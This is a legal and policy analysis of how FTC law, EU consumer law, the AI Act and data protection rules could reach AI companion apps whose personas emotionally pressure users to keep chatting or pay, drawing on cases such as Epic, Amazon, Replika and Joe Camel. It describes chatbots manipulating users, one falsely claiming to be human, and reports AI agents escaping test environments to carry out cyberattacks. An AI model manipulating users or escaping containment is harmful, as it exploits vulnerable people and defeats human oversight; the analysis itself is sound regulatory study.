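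In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing and inconsistent button layouts led players to buy items by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the in-game currency without a parent's consent. Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company, cutting them off from things they had already bought.

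The FTC treated both the unauthorised charges and the locked accounts as unfair. The injury was easy to see in billing records, players could not reasonably avoid charges they did not know they were making, and the confusing button benefited only Epic. More than a million users had complained. The order requires Epic to obtain express consent before charging and bars it from locking accounts over disputed charges.

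A separate settlement imposed a $275 million penalty under the children's privacy law alone, but it also included an unfairness claim that is more relevant here. *Fortnite* connected children and teenagers to strangers with voice and text chat switched on by default. The FTC alleged that some had been bullied, threatened, harassed or exposed to traumatic subjects such as suicide. The settlement required Epic to turn chat off by default for minors. This shows that the FTC is willing to treat a default setting as unfair because it leads to psychological harm, although other players inflicted the harm in this case and no court tested the theory.

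In September 2025, a few days into a trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscription, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent, through checkout screens that made the option to decline hard to find, and had deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. By the FTC's count, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

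The FTC's case against Amazon relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 as well as on unfairness. The Act requires online sellers of renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get the buyer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. Under the Act, the FTC does not have to prove injury and can seek penalties for a first offence, which it generally cannot do for unfairness alone. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Act by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

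The settlement's refund terms treated low use as a sign that a member had not wanted the service. Members who had signed up through certain screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year received automatic payments of up to $51. That test is sensible for accidental subscribers, but someone dependent on a companion may use it for hours every day and would be classified as a satisfied customer.

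### The click-to-cancel rule

In October 2024, the FTC tried to set a general standard for cancelling subscriptions. Its click-to-cancel rule would have required cancellation to be at least as easy as signing up. It would have barred companies from making customers talk to a person or a chatbot to cancel if they had not done so to subscribe.

An earlier draft would have required companies to ask customers before making offers to retain them, but the FTC dropped this requirement from the final version. A companion provider could therefore have complied while showing one sad message from the persona on the cancellation screen, as long as the user could still cancel easily.

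A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on 8 July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main parts, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The law requires that analysis when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The court did not decide whether difficult cancellation was unfair.

The FTC has started over, inviting comments on a petition for a new rule in December 2025 and sending a draft advance notice to the White House for review in January 2026. No replacement appears to be in force. The process is slow by design, because the FTC Act requires the agency to publish an advance notice, show that the practice is widespread, and hold a hearing where interested parties may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. For now, the agency relies on the 2010 law and individual cases, such as the settlement with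 Match Group.

That law applies to companion subscriptions too. If a persona's pleas add screens to the cancellation process, the FTC can ask whether cancelling is still simple, without having to prove that anyone was distressed. The law is much less useful when the persona pleads with a user who is only saying goodnight.

### Lost time

The Epic and Amazon refunds compensated people for unwanted charges. Lost time has rarely been the main injury in an unfairness case. The best precedent for counting it is the case against John Zuccarini, who registered about 6,000 web addresses that were misspellings of popular sites. Visitors could not get rid of the advertisements because closing one window opened several more. The FTC counted their lost time as part of the injury, along with any work they lost if they had to turn off the computer.

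Beales's account shows how limited that theory is. He distinguished Zuccarini's sites from ordinary pop-up windows, which cause almost no injury, and emphasised how severe the obstruction was. He also thought the FTC should respect a choice that consumers could have made differently. He wrote that some people might argue that fast food does more harm than good, but that Congress should decide whether to ban it. A companion provider would make the same argument about a user who knows that the app takes up too much time and opens it anyway.

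### The example app's plea

In the example app, an adult says goodbye and the persona pleads with them to stay. Emotional neglect, the most similar tactic in the farewell experiments, kept people in the conversation about 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply. For someone who says goodbye once a day, that adds up to about 13 minutes a month. Across a million such users, the total would be roughly 7,200 hours a day.

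The FTC could argue that keeping users in a chat for an extra half-minute is a small harm to a large number of people. The argument seems weak because the estimate comes from one conversation with a test chatbot, and some participants may have welcomed the extra time. Participants' anger would not ordinarily count as harm. The plea also does not clearly cost users money, since it made people more inclined to quit the app. The FTC would need to show that the plea delays cancellations in practice, which the provider could test on its own users.

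The FTC would have even more difficulty showing that users could not reasonably avoid the harm. A user can close the app without replying, unlike the dance students whom salesmen kept in the room. The FTC's best answer would be that the provider cultivated the user's attachment and then exploited it when the user tried to leave. That attachment might impede free choice for someone who has repeatedly tried to cut down and failed. But no court has accepted this argument about a chatbot, and the FTC would have to show that attachment impeded the choices of a substantial number of users, not just that many were fond of the app.

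The FTC has a stronger position on benefits. The relief that a lonely person gets from a companion comes from the conversation, and most of it would remain if the persona simply said goodnight. In the audit, Flourish did not plead with users who said goodbye. Some adults want a dramatic character that misses them, and the provider could offer that as an option. These users would lose something under an order against all expressions of sadness, but little under one that barred only pleading after a clear goodbye.

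The FTC would probably lose a case about the plea alone, because its argument for injury is weak and an ordinary adult can avoid the harm.

### A younger user, a paid message and internal data

If the user were 14, the FTC could no longer assume that the user could judge the plea as an adult would, and parents might not know about the conversations. In his 2004 article, Beales wrote that the FTC's children's cases succeeded because parents generally could not prevent the practices involved. The provider would answer that it offers parental controls, so their effectiveness would matter.

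An unfairness claim still requires substantial injury when the user is a minor. The FTC has acted on risks to children before anyone was hurt, as when it challenged a rice advertisement that showed a young child cooking without an adult. The risk of a child being burned by a stove is well known. A persona's plea might cause lost sleep or a deeper attachment, but no trial has measured either in minors who use companions. The FTC would have a stronger case if the persona also pleaded late at night or discouraged a child from turning to a parent in a crisis.

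Suppose the user is an adult again, but the persona says it has one last message and the app charges $3 to open it. The injury is now financial and appears in the provider's sales records. If one tap charges the user without showing the price, the case resembles Epic and would be strong. The same would be true of the example app's locked photo.

If the app clearly shows the price and asks for confirmation, the user has consented. The FTC would then have to argue that emotional pressure made the consent less than free, as in the dance-studio case. That is more promising than a case about lost time, but the amounts are small and the user can refuse. The cases on paid phone lines for children are a better precedent if a child opens the message and a parent pays. They also show that companies charged for conversations with fictional characters before AI companions existed, although the Popeye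 line did not ask callers to stay on.

The last variation leaves the adult and the free plea as they were, but gives the FTC internal data. In this version, the provider tested the plea on a random half of its users and found that they slept less, spent more, and failed more often when they tried to cut down. These results would be direct evidence of causation. They would also help the FTC on avoidability, because they would show that people were trying to leave and could not. The FTC would not have to prove intent, and the provider would find it hard to dismiss the harm as speculative.

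Data showing only longer sessions or higher attachment scores would help the FTC much less, since a company could describe both as signs of a good product. The FTC would need a link to financial loss, damage to health or another concrete harm. Data with such a link would probably support the strongest case against the plea itself. A case based on the hidden charge would be easier to prove but would not cover pleas that involve no charge.

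Even a successful first case under Section 5 would normally lead to an order to stop, with penalties only if the provider later violated the order.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

The FTC has asked for this kind of internal evidence. On 11 September 2025 it announced orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. All three commissioners approved the orders. The announcement focused on children and teenagers.

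The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines companions broadly enough to include general-purpose chatbots. It gave companies 45 days to answer questions that mostly covered the period since January 2022. It asked for monthly revenue by source and age group, and for any connection the company had made between revenue and product use. It also asked about features designed or likely to make conversations longer or more frequent, which covers farewell tactics whether or not anyone intended them.

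The FTC also required companies to explain how they designed and approved characters and what design choices they had made to compete with rivals, and to list the 100 most popular characters of each year. For the 25 most popular in each age group, it asked for the system prompts and other data that shaped what the characters wrote. It considered a companion's output to include messages sent to bring users back to the app.

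In its order, the FTC also asked for the median, 75th-percentile and 95th-percentile time users spent each day. The 95th percentile reflects use by the heaviest users, who matter most for dependence. Companies had to hand over research on negative effects, including experiments on users, and the FTC's definition of a negative effect included "extended or excessive use". The FTC also asked for concerns raised by employees. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had mentioned reports that staff might have warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users, according to The Washington Times (2025).

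The study is less thorough on older people. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* lists children and the elderly as vulnerable groups, but the order puts everyone aged 25 or over into one category. In a February letter, the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) asked the FTC to consider older and disabled adults separately. They cited Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who was fatally injured while travelling to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was a real person and given him an address. His case weakens the assumption that every adult can avoid the harm, although a chatbot's false claim to be human also fits the law of deception.

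As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study or brought a case against any of the seven companies over companion design. Such studies often take years and usually end in a staff report, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The law firm adds that the FTC does not use the answers for law enforcement, although they can influence which cases it brings later. For such a case, the FTC would probably have to demand the key documents again in a separate investigation.

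In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks to young users. Ferguson, who became chairman days later, opposed the referral, and no public lawsuit appears to have followed.

The FTC has since opened a different investigation into AI companies. In September 2026, it confirmed that it was examining the risks that products from OpenAI, Anthropic and others pose to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The investigation reportedly followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes subpoenas about such incidents, not about emotional dependence or persona design.

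## European law on unfair commercial practices

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an authority acting against a companion's plea has to show that the plea was likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It does not have to show that the plea injured anyone, whereas an American case must show substantial injury and is weakest on that point.

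Each of the 27 member states has written the Directive into national law, which national authorities and courts enforce. The EU's Court of Justice decides how they must interpret the Directive.

### How the Directive works

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers anything a business does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, before, during or after the sale. A persona's conversation is the service that the provider supplies, so a European authority has less need than the FTC to prove that the persona's words are advertising.

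An authority normally starts with the most specific rules. Annex I to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists more than 40 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, whatever their effect on consumers. None concerns a chatbot's expressions of affection. The closest is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. That entry also addresses the use of guilt to sell, but it is limited to appeals about the trader's livelihood and does not cover a chatbot character that claims to be lonely.

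If nothing on the list applies, the authority considers whether the practice is misleading or aggressive. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer, or if the trader leaves out important information or hides a commercial purpose. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence is likely to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Relevant factors include the timing and persistence of the pressure, obstacles to ending a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

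A general clause in Article 5 covers other unfair practices. The practice must fall short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader. It must also be likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.

All these rules except the annex also require that the practice be likely to cause the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. The Directive defines a transactional decision as one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right.

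Courts usually assess a commercial practice by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about a bank that offered insurance together with loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. A provider of AI companions therefore cannot rely solely on arguing that a rational adult would ignore a plea from software.

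If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour of only a group that is particularly vulnerable to it because of infirmity, age or credulity, the authority instead takes the viewpoint of that group's average member. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission treats this list as open and includes vulnerability that depends on circumstances. One of its examples is a trader that detects a teenager's low mood and uses it to time emotional advertising. A companion app has that kind of information whenever a user confides in it.

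An authority does not have to prove intent or show that many people were affected. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even if it affected only one customer and was an honest mistake. The authority also does not need a survey, because the average consumer is a legal standard that national courts apply using their own judgement.

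### Whether staying in a conversation is a transactional decision

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is hard to apply to an AI companion's plea for a user to keep chatting, because a user who stays for another minute does not buy or sign anything. If staying is not a transactional decision, the Directive's rules on misleading and aggressive practices do not apply to the plea, however strong the pressure.

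The Court of Justice has interpreted "transactional decision" broadly. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) concerned an Italian supermarket that advertised a cheap laptop it did not have in stock. The Court held that the term includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering the shop. This interpretation more easily covers a companion's plea that leads to a subscription screen than one that leads only to more conversation.

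The 2021 guidance goes further, stating that traders who capture consumers' attention can cause them to make transactional decisions such as continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. The guidance does not bind courts, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the point. An academic article, *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice*, argues that courts should treat addictive designs as prohibited by the Directive, either as undue influence or under the general clause.

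The argument that continuing to chat is a transactional decision is more convincing when an extra minute can earn the provider money directly, through advertising or message limits, than when users pay a flat monthly fee. A plea on the cancellation screen clearly targets a transactional decision, because the Directive's definition covers both keeping a product and ending a contract.

### The example app's plea and photo

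The argument that the example app's plea is misleading has the same weakness in Europe as in America, since most adults know that software will not miss them. The rules on aggressive practices fit better because they concern pressure on consumers rather than what consumers believe.

The provider would reply that it has no position of power over someone who can close the app. *Orange Polska* (2019) gives this reply some support. Customers in that case had to accept or refuse a phone contract while a courier waited. The Court of Justice described undue influence as pressure that forcibly conditions the consumer's will, and held that the courier's presence alone did not make the practice aggressive. But it accepted that further pressure could do so, for example by making customers uncomfortable and confusing their thinking.

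The Commission's guidance also mentions making consumers feel guilty about a choice as a possible form of undue influence. An authority could combine these points to argue that the provider's power comes from the attachment it cultivated. No EU court appears to have considered that argument in a case about a chatbot.

The farewell experiments are more useful here than in an American unfairness case because the Directive requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done, and the participants who received a neutral reply provide it. Still, a court might not regard an extra 26 seconds as a *significant* loss of free choice. The general clause requires only an *appreciable* impairment, but also a lack of professional diligence. An authority could argue that a careful provider would respect a clear goodbye, and cite Flourish, which did.

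A case about the persona's plea in ordinary conversation therefore seems arguable but uncertain. It would be fairly strong if the persona also pleaded while the user was trying to cancel.

Paying to open the locked photo is a transactional decision. If the persona presents the photo as something private between partners and the price appears only after the user taps, the provider may have hidden its commercial purpose. If the price is clear from the start, the authority would again have to show undue influence. No experiment has tested whether affection makes people buy such photos, but the authority needs to show only that this is likely. It could ask for the provider's sales data.

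The timing of the offer could also matter, for example if the persona offers the photo just after the user describes a bereavement. Exploiting a grave misfortune counts against a trader only if the trader is aware of it, and it is unclear whether a provider is "aware" of something a user told its software but no employee read. A provider that built the app to detect sadness and respond with offers would find it hard to claim it was unaware.

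The annex gives children firmer protection by banning advertisements that directly urge them to buy something. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over *Fortnite*, partly for phrases such as "Get it now" and partly for misleading countdown timers. Epic disputed the decision. A persona that told a 14-year-old to pay to unlock its photo would probably break the ban if the message counted as an advertisement. The Dutch authority could act on the wording of the sales pitch, whereas the American case against Epic over purchases relied on unauthorised charges.

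European law treats the slogan "a partner who truly cares" much as American law does. The Directive allows obvious exaggeration, but authorities can ask a trader for evidence to support a factual claim.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. A regulation applies to companies directly, without needing national laws. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the main reason for the change, because the Commission wants to pursue some cases itself and can enforce only rules that apply directly. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text and may change it.

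The table compares the parts most relevant to companions.

| Subject | Current Directive | Proposed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to use a service | A transactional decision according to non-binding guidance | A transactional decision in the law itself (Article 3(3)) |
| Grounds of vulnerability | Infirmity, age or credulity | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement (Article 5(3)) |
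| Manipulative interfaces | No specific rule | A ban for every trader with an online interface (Article 10) |
| Practices that are always unfair | A list that only legislators can extend | A new digital section, which the Commission can extend (Article 10 and Annex I) |
| Addictive features | No specific rule | Mostly a duty to let users switch them off (Article 17) |
| Highest fines in large cross-border cases | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover when the Commission acts (Article 35) |

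Article 3(3) would remove the biggest legal obstacle to a case against the plea, which is having to argue that staying in a conversation is a transactional decision. An authority could then concentrate on whether the plea distorted that decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe the provision as clarifying how lawyers already interpret the Directive.

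The new vulnerability test is harder to assess. Sibony and colleagues welcome it because it recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough, and mentions loneliness and emotional distress among the conditions that change how people respond to commercial pressure. The gravity requirement does limit the test. A recently widowed user would probably meet it, but someone who is merely lonely on most evenings might not. The 2021 guidance already treats vulnerability as context-dependent and sets no such threshold, so the new wording could protect some lonely users less than the guidance does.

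Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar ban in the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the Directive already covers. A companion app built around private chats is probably not a platform in that sense, so Article 10 would close a gap. A provider might argue that "interface" means buttons and menus, not the persona's words, but this argument seems weak because other EU consumer rules define an online interface as any software, including an app.

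### Whether the new blacklist would cover a plea

The proposal would add ten digital practices to the list of those that are always unfair. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* listed them from a leaked draft two days before the proposal was published. Three could affect AI companions: constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user. Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that the published list includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse a decision.

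One plea after a goodbye would probably not count as repeated pressure, but pleading every time the user repeated the goodbye might. The entry on notifications seems written for messages that invent a human contact, such as those from JDI Dating's Virtual Cupids. When a companion app sends "I miss you", the persona has in a sense contacted the user, who knows it is software.

The Commission could add practices to the digital part of the list by delegated act, which lets it amend details of a law without a new legislative process. It could therefore ban farewell tactics by name if evidence against them accumulated. Sibony and colleagues would extend this power to the whole blacklist, since offline practices change too. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises a possible legal objection, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright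 ban might be one.

### The off switch for addictive features

Article 17 concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and what Domínguez de Olazábal calls "certain AI interactions". The European Commission had already used the idea of addictive design in enforcement. However, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text with this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, which concerns minors.

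The proposal seems to cover AI companions by describing what they do. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the leaked draft, says that users would have the right to switch off AI features that simulate interpersonal relationships to encourage continued interaction. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, online shops, streaming and games among the main services covered, but not companions. This omission matters little for Article 10, which applies to every trader with an online interface.

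The switch's effect in a companion app is unclear. Customers pay for a simulated relationship, so switching it off entirely would amount to switching off the product. A switch for particular behaviours, such as pleas, unprompted messages and streaks, would be more useful. A provider could also argue that its persona simulates a relationship because users want one, not to prolong sessions. Training data that rewarded longer conversations would be good evidence against that argument.

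Under the proposal, any breach of its digital chapter, including Article 17, would automatically be unfair. If the example app had no switch, an authority would only have to show that the plea was the kind of feature Article 17 covers. If the app had one, the plea would stay on until the user found the switch and used it. People who find it hard to leave a companion may be especially reluctant to turn off its pleas, although nobody has tested this.

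The Commission considered requiring providers to leave such features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The published text also lacks a broader ban on advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found in the impact assessment's preferred option. Article 12 would instead ban advertising based on profiling when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data about health or sex life. This could still affect companions funded by advertising, because users often discuss their health and sex lives with them.

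The rules on payments would help users in smaller ways. Article 14 would require traders to show the real-money price of anything sold for a paid virtual currency, such as the currencies in companion apps. Article 13 would ban personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, but only when those prices are likely to cause harm. Neither article would stop the example app from selling its photo to an adult at a clearly stated price.

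The Commission could impose the 6% fine only for infringements that are widespread across the EU. An infringement involving a companion sold in every national app store could qualify. The fine would be modest for a small provider, though, since a company with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €1.2 million. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force.

### Arguments over the reform

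European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, wants stricter rules. In a position paper published before the proposal, EDRi (2026) argued that deceptive and addictive design is a structural problem that shapes people's decisions before they make a choice. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser there, welcomes the blacklist but compares the off switch to cookie banners, which gave people tedious choices and made them resent privacy law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. Providers might also use the off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation, which Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to rule out.

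The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, has concentrated more on companions. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* warns that chatbots often start intimate relationships with their users. In his paper for the centre, Goutbeek calls for restrictions on advertising in emotional AI and a duty of care for providers. The advertising restrictions would remove one reason for providers to prolong emotional conversations, though subscriptions and paid photos would still give them others. A duty of care would require providers to look for harm and act on it before an authority found a particular victim. It would suit companions well because the providers hold the data, but its effect would depend on whether regulators could inspect that data. Goutbeek doubts that regulators can enforce even existing rules without a system for monitoring addictive and manipulative features.

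Industry groups argue that existing law is enough, or at least that nobody has yet shown otherwise. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, published a joint letter in March opposing a longer blacklist and prescriptive design rules. The letter says the case for reform relies on a 2024 review of consumer law that came too early to assess the full effects of the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Eastmoney reports that the German government also doubted the need for a regulation and preferred to amend the existing directives.

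*Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* reads the current Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as already prohibiting addictive hooks, and the Commission's guidance supports much of this reading. But authorities must prove breaches case by case, and the prohibition has not prevented the practices. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, has cited a finding that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). The case for relying on the newer laws is also weaker for companions than for social media, because the Digital Services Act mostly does not apply to private chats.

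The sharpest objection comes from ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, which says the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction, and that it confuses addiction with engagement. On this view, a definition based on "excessive" use could include a gripping novel. The criticism is fair about the word "addictive", since no trial has tested whether companion users find it hard to stop.

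It has much less force against Articles 3 and 10, which do not depend on addiction. Authorities using those articles would have to show that a design distorts a choice, and the farewell experiments provide some evidence of that. The Commission also treats lost time as a harm to consumers, which American regulators have rarely done. In its impact assessment, it estimates the benefits at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved. Eastmoney reports a recurring cost to businesses of €678 million a year. Neither figure is specific to AI companions.

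### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

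Much of this wording resembles the Directive's, but the AI Act applies to any decision, so it doesn't matter whether staying in a conversation is a commercial choice. However, the Act requires significant harm, which the Directive does not.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), explains that these vulnerabilities must result from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and that this ban also requires significant harm. The ban could cover a companion aimed at children. Adult loneliness is hard to fit into the list because people of any age, health or income can be lonely.

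The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Under the guidelines, harm can be psychological, physical or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and whether it accumulates. One example is a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users attached, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. A therapeutic chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking would probably not cause significant harm, so it would not fall under the ban.

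Under the guidelines, the ban can also apply to techniques that nobody at the company designed, such as manipulation that a model learned from its training data or from a training process that rewarded it. A provider is in a better position if the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable steps to prevent it. This removes much of the difficulty of proving where a persona's plea came from and gives providers a reason to test for pleas before release.

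Even so, the example app's plea would almost certainly fall below the harm threshold on current evidence. Half a minute of extra conversation is not significant harm, and the month-long trials found no average effect on emotional health. An authority would have a stronger case if logs showed the persona pleading with suicidal users to stay instead of directing them to help, or if internal tests linked the plea to serious loss of sleep. The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, so the authority could act before anyone died. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the drafters of the AI Act did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind, which may explain why the article fits extreme cases better than ordinary attachment. No authority appears to have used the article against a companion provider.

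### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

The best-known European penalty against a companion provider came under data protection law. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika users in Italy, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Luka claimed to exclude minors, but the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and it gave replies unsuitable for children.

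In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, and announced the decision in May. It found that at the time of the Garante's 2023 order, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of checking users' ages. The age checks Luka introduced later still had flaws.

Concern about emotional harm prompted the Garante's case against Replika, but the violations concerned the handling of data, so the Garante did not have to prove that Replika had made anyone dependent or distorted anyone's decisions. A provider could correct all of the violations and keep an affectionate persona that pleads with users to stay. The example app could likewise have a sound privacy policy and reliable age checks and still make the same plea.

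Data protection law may have more effect on how providers build such personas. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. A user who agrees to have messages stored so that the persona can remember them has not necessarily agreed to let the company train a model on them. When the Garante fined Luka, it also opened a separate inquiry into how the company handled data in developing and training the model behind Replika. If the example app's provider trained its model on private conversations to learn which replies keep people talking, as Chai did with its own logs, an authority could ask the provider for its legal basis.

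## What limits on tobacco marketing teach

General consumer law applies to AI companions as it does to other products and services. For a few products, governments have decided that this law is not enough and have restricted marketing directly. They have restricted tobacco marketing the most, and critics of AI companions often use tobacco as a comparison. The best-known American dispute over tobacco advertising was about Joe Camel, who, like an AI companion, was an invented character.

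### Warnings and the broadcast ban

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General published a review of about 7,000 articles on smoking and health. It concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and that the average male smoker's risk of the disease was nine to ten times a non-smoker's. The next year, Congress required every cigarette pack to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The warning described the product, so nobody had to prove that any advertisement had affected people's behavior or health.

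Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. It had the medical evidence and was concerned about children who watched television, but it had little research on whether a ban would reduce smoking. Since 1967, stations that carried cigarette advertisements had also been required to broadcast anti-smoking messages, and most of these disappeared along with the advertisements.

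Cigarette manufacturers shifted their marketing money to promotions such as sponsoring motor racing. According to *The Marlboro Grand Prix* (Blum, 1991), promotions made up about a quarter of their marketing budgets in 1975 and two thirds in 1988. By then, manufacturers were spending $3.3 billion a year on marketing cigarettes, more than was spent on any other consumer product.

### Joe Camel

Around 1987, R.J. Reynolds began advertising Camel cigarettes in America with a cartoon camel known as Old Joe or Joe Camel. The tobacco industry said cigarette advertising persuaded adult smokers to change brands and did not recruit children.

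Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991) studied the character's appeal to the young in *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that December. They asked 229 preschool children to match 22 logos with pictures of 12 products. About half matched Joe Camel with a cigarette, compared with the 8% expected from guessing. Among six-year-olds the share was 91.3%, about the same as for the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse logo. That figure became famous, although it came from only 23 children. Only 10% of the whole sample matched the Surgeon General's warning with a cigarette, which is unsurprising because few children that age can read. Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict whether any of the children would smoke.

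*RJR Nabisco's cartoon camel promotes Camel cigarettes to children* (1991) compared high-school students with adults. Of the students, 97.7% had seen the character and 93.6% could name the brand, compared with 72.2% and 57.7% of the adults. The study reported that Camel's share of the underage market had risen from 0.5% to 32.8%, a share worth an estimated $476 million a year.

That rise was probably exaggerated. Education Week (1992) reported that the lower figure came from seven surveys between 1976 and 1988, and the higher one from a separate survey of students in five states. Later estimates of the rise were smaller but still large.

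| Source of the estimate | Camel's underage share before the campaign | Share during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The 1991 study | Under 0.5% (1976–88) | 32.8% (1990–91) |
| FTC officials, in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Joe Camel’ Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says* | Under 3% (1987) | 13–16% (1993) |
| Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Camel History*, citing Reynolds's documents | 2.4% of those aged 14 to 17 (1979) | 13.3% of teenagers (1993) |

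None of these figures shows whether the new Camel smokers would otherwise have smoked Marlboro or not smoked at all. The FTC closed its first investigation over that question in 1994, by three votes to two. The majority accepted that smoking harmed children, but wanted proof that the campaign had led more of them to smoke. They wrote that many people found this link intuitive, but "the evidence to support that intuition is not there". Azcuenaga (1997) reprinted that explanation in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga* when the FTC changed course three years later.

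In May 1997 the FTC sued after all, again by three votes to two. The Joe Camel ads contained no factual claim that the FTC could call false, so the agency argued that they were unfair. The FTC's *Complaint* (1997) alleged that Reynolds had set out to attract people choosing their first regular brand, and that it knew or should have known that the character would appeal to minors. It also alleged that Camel had become more popular among underage smokers than among adult ones. The injury it alleged was addiction and disease, which many children did not understand well enough to avoid.

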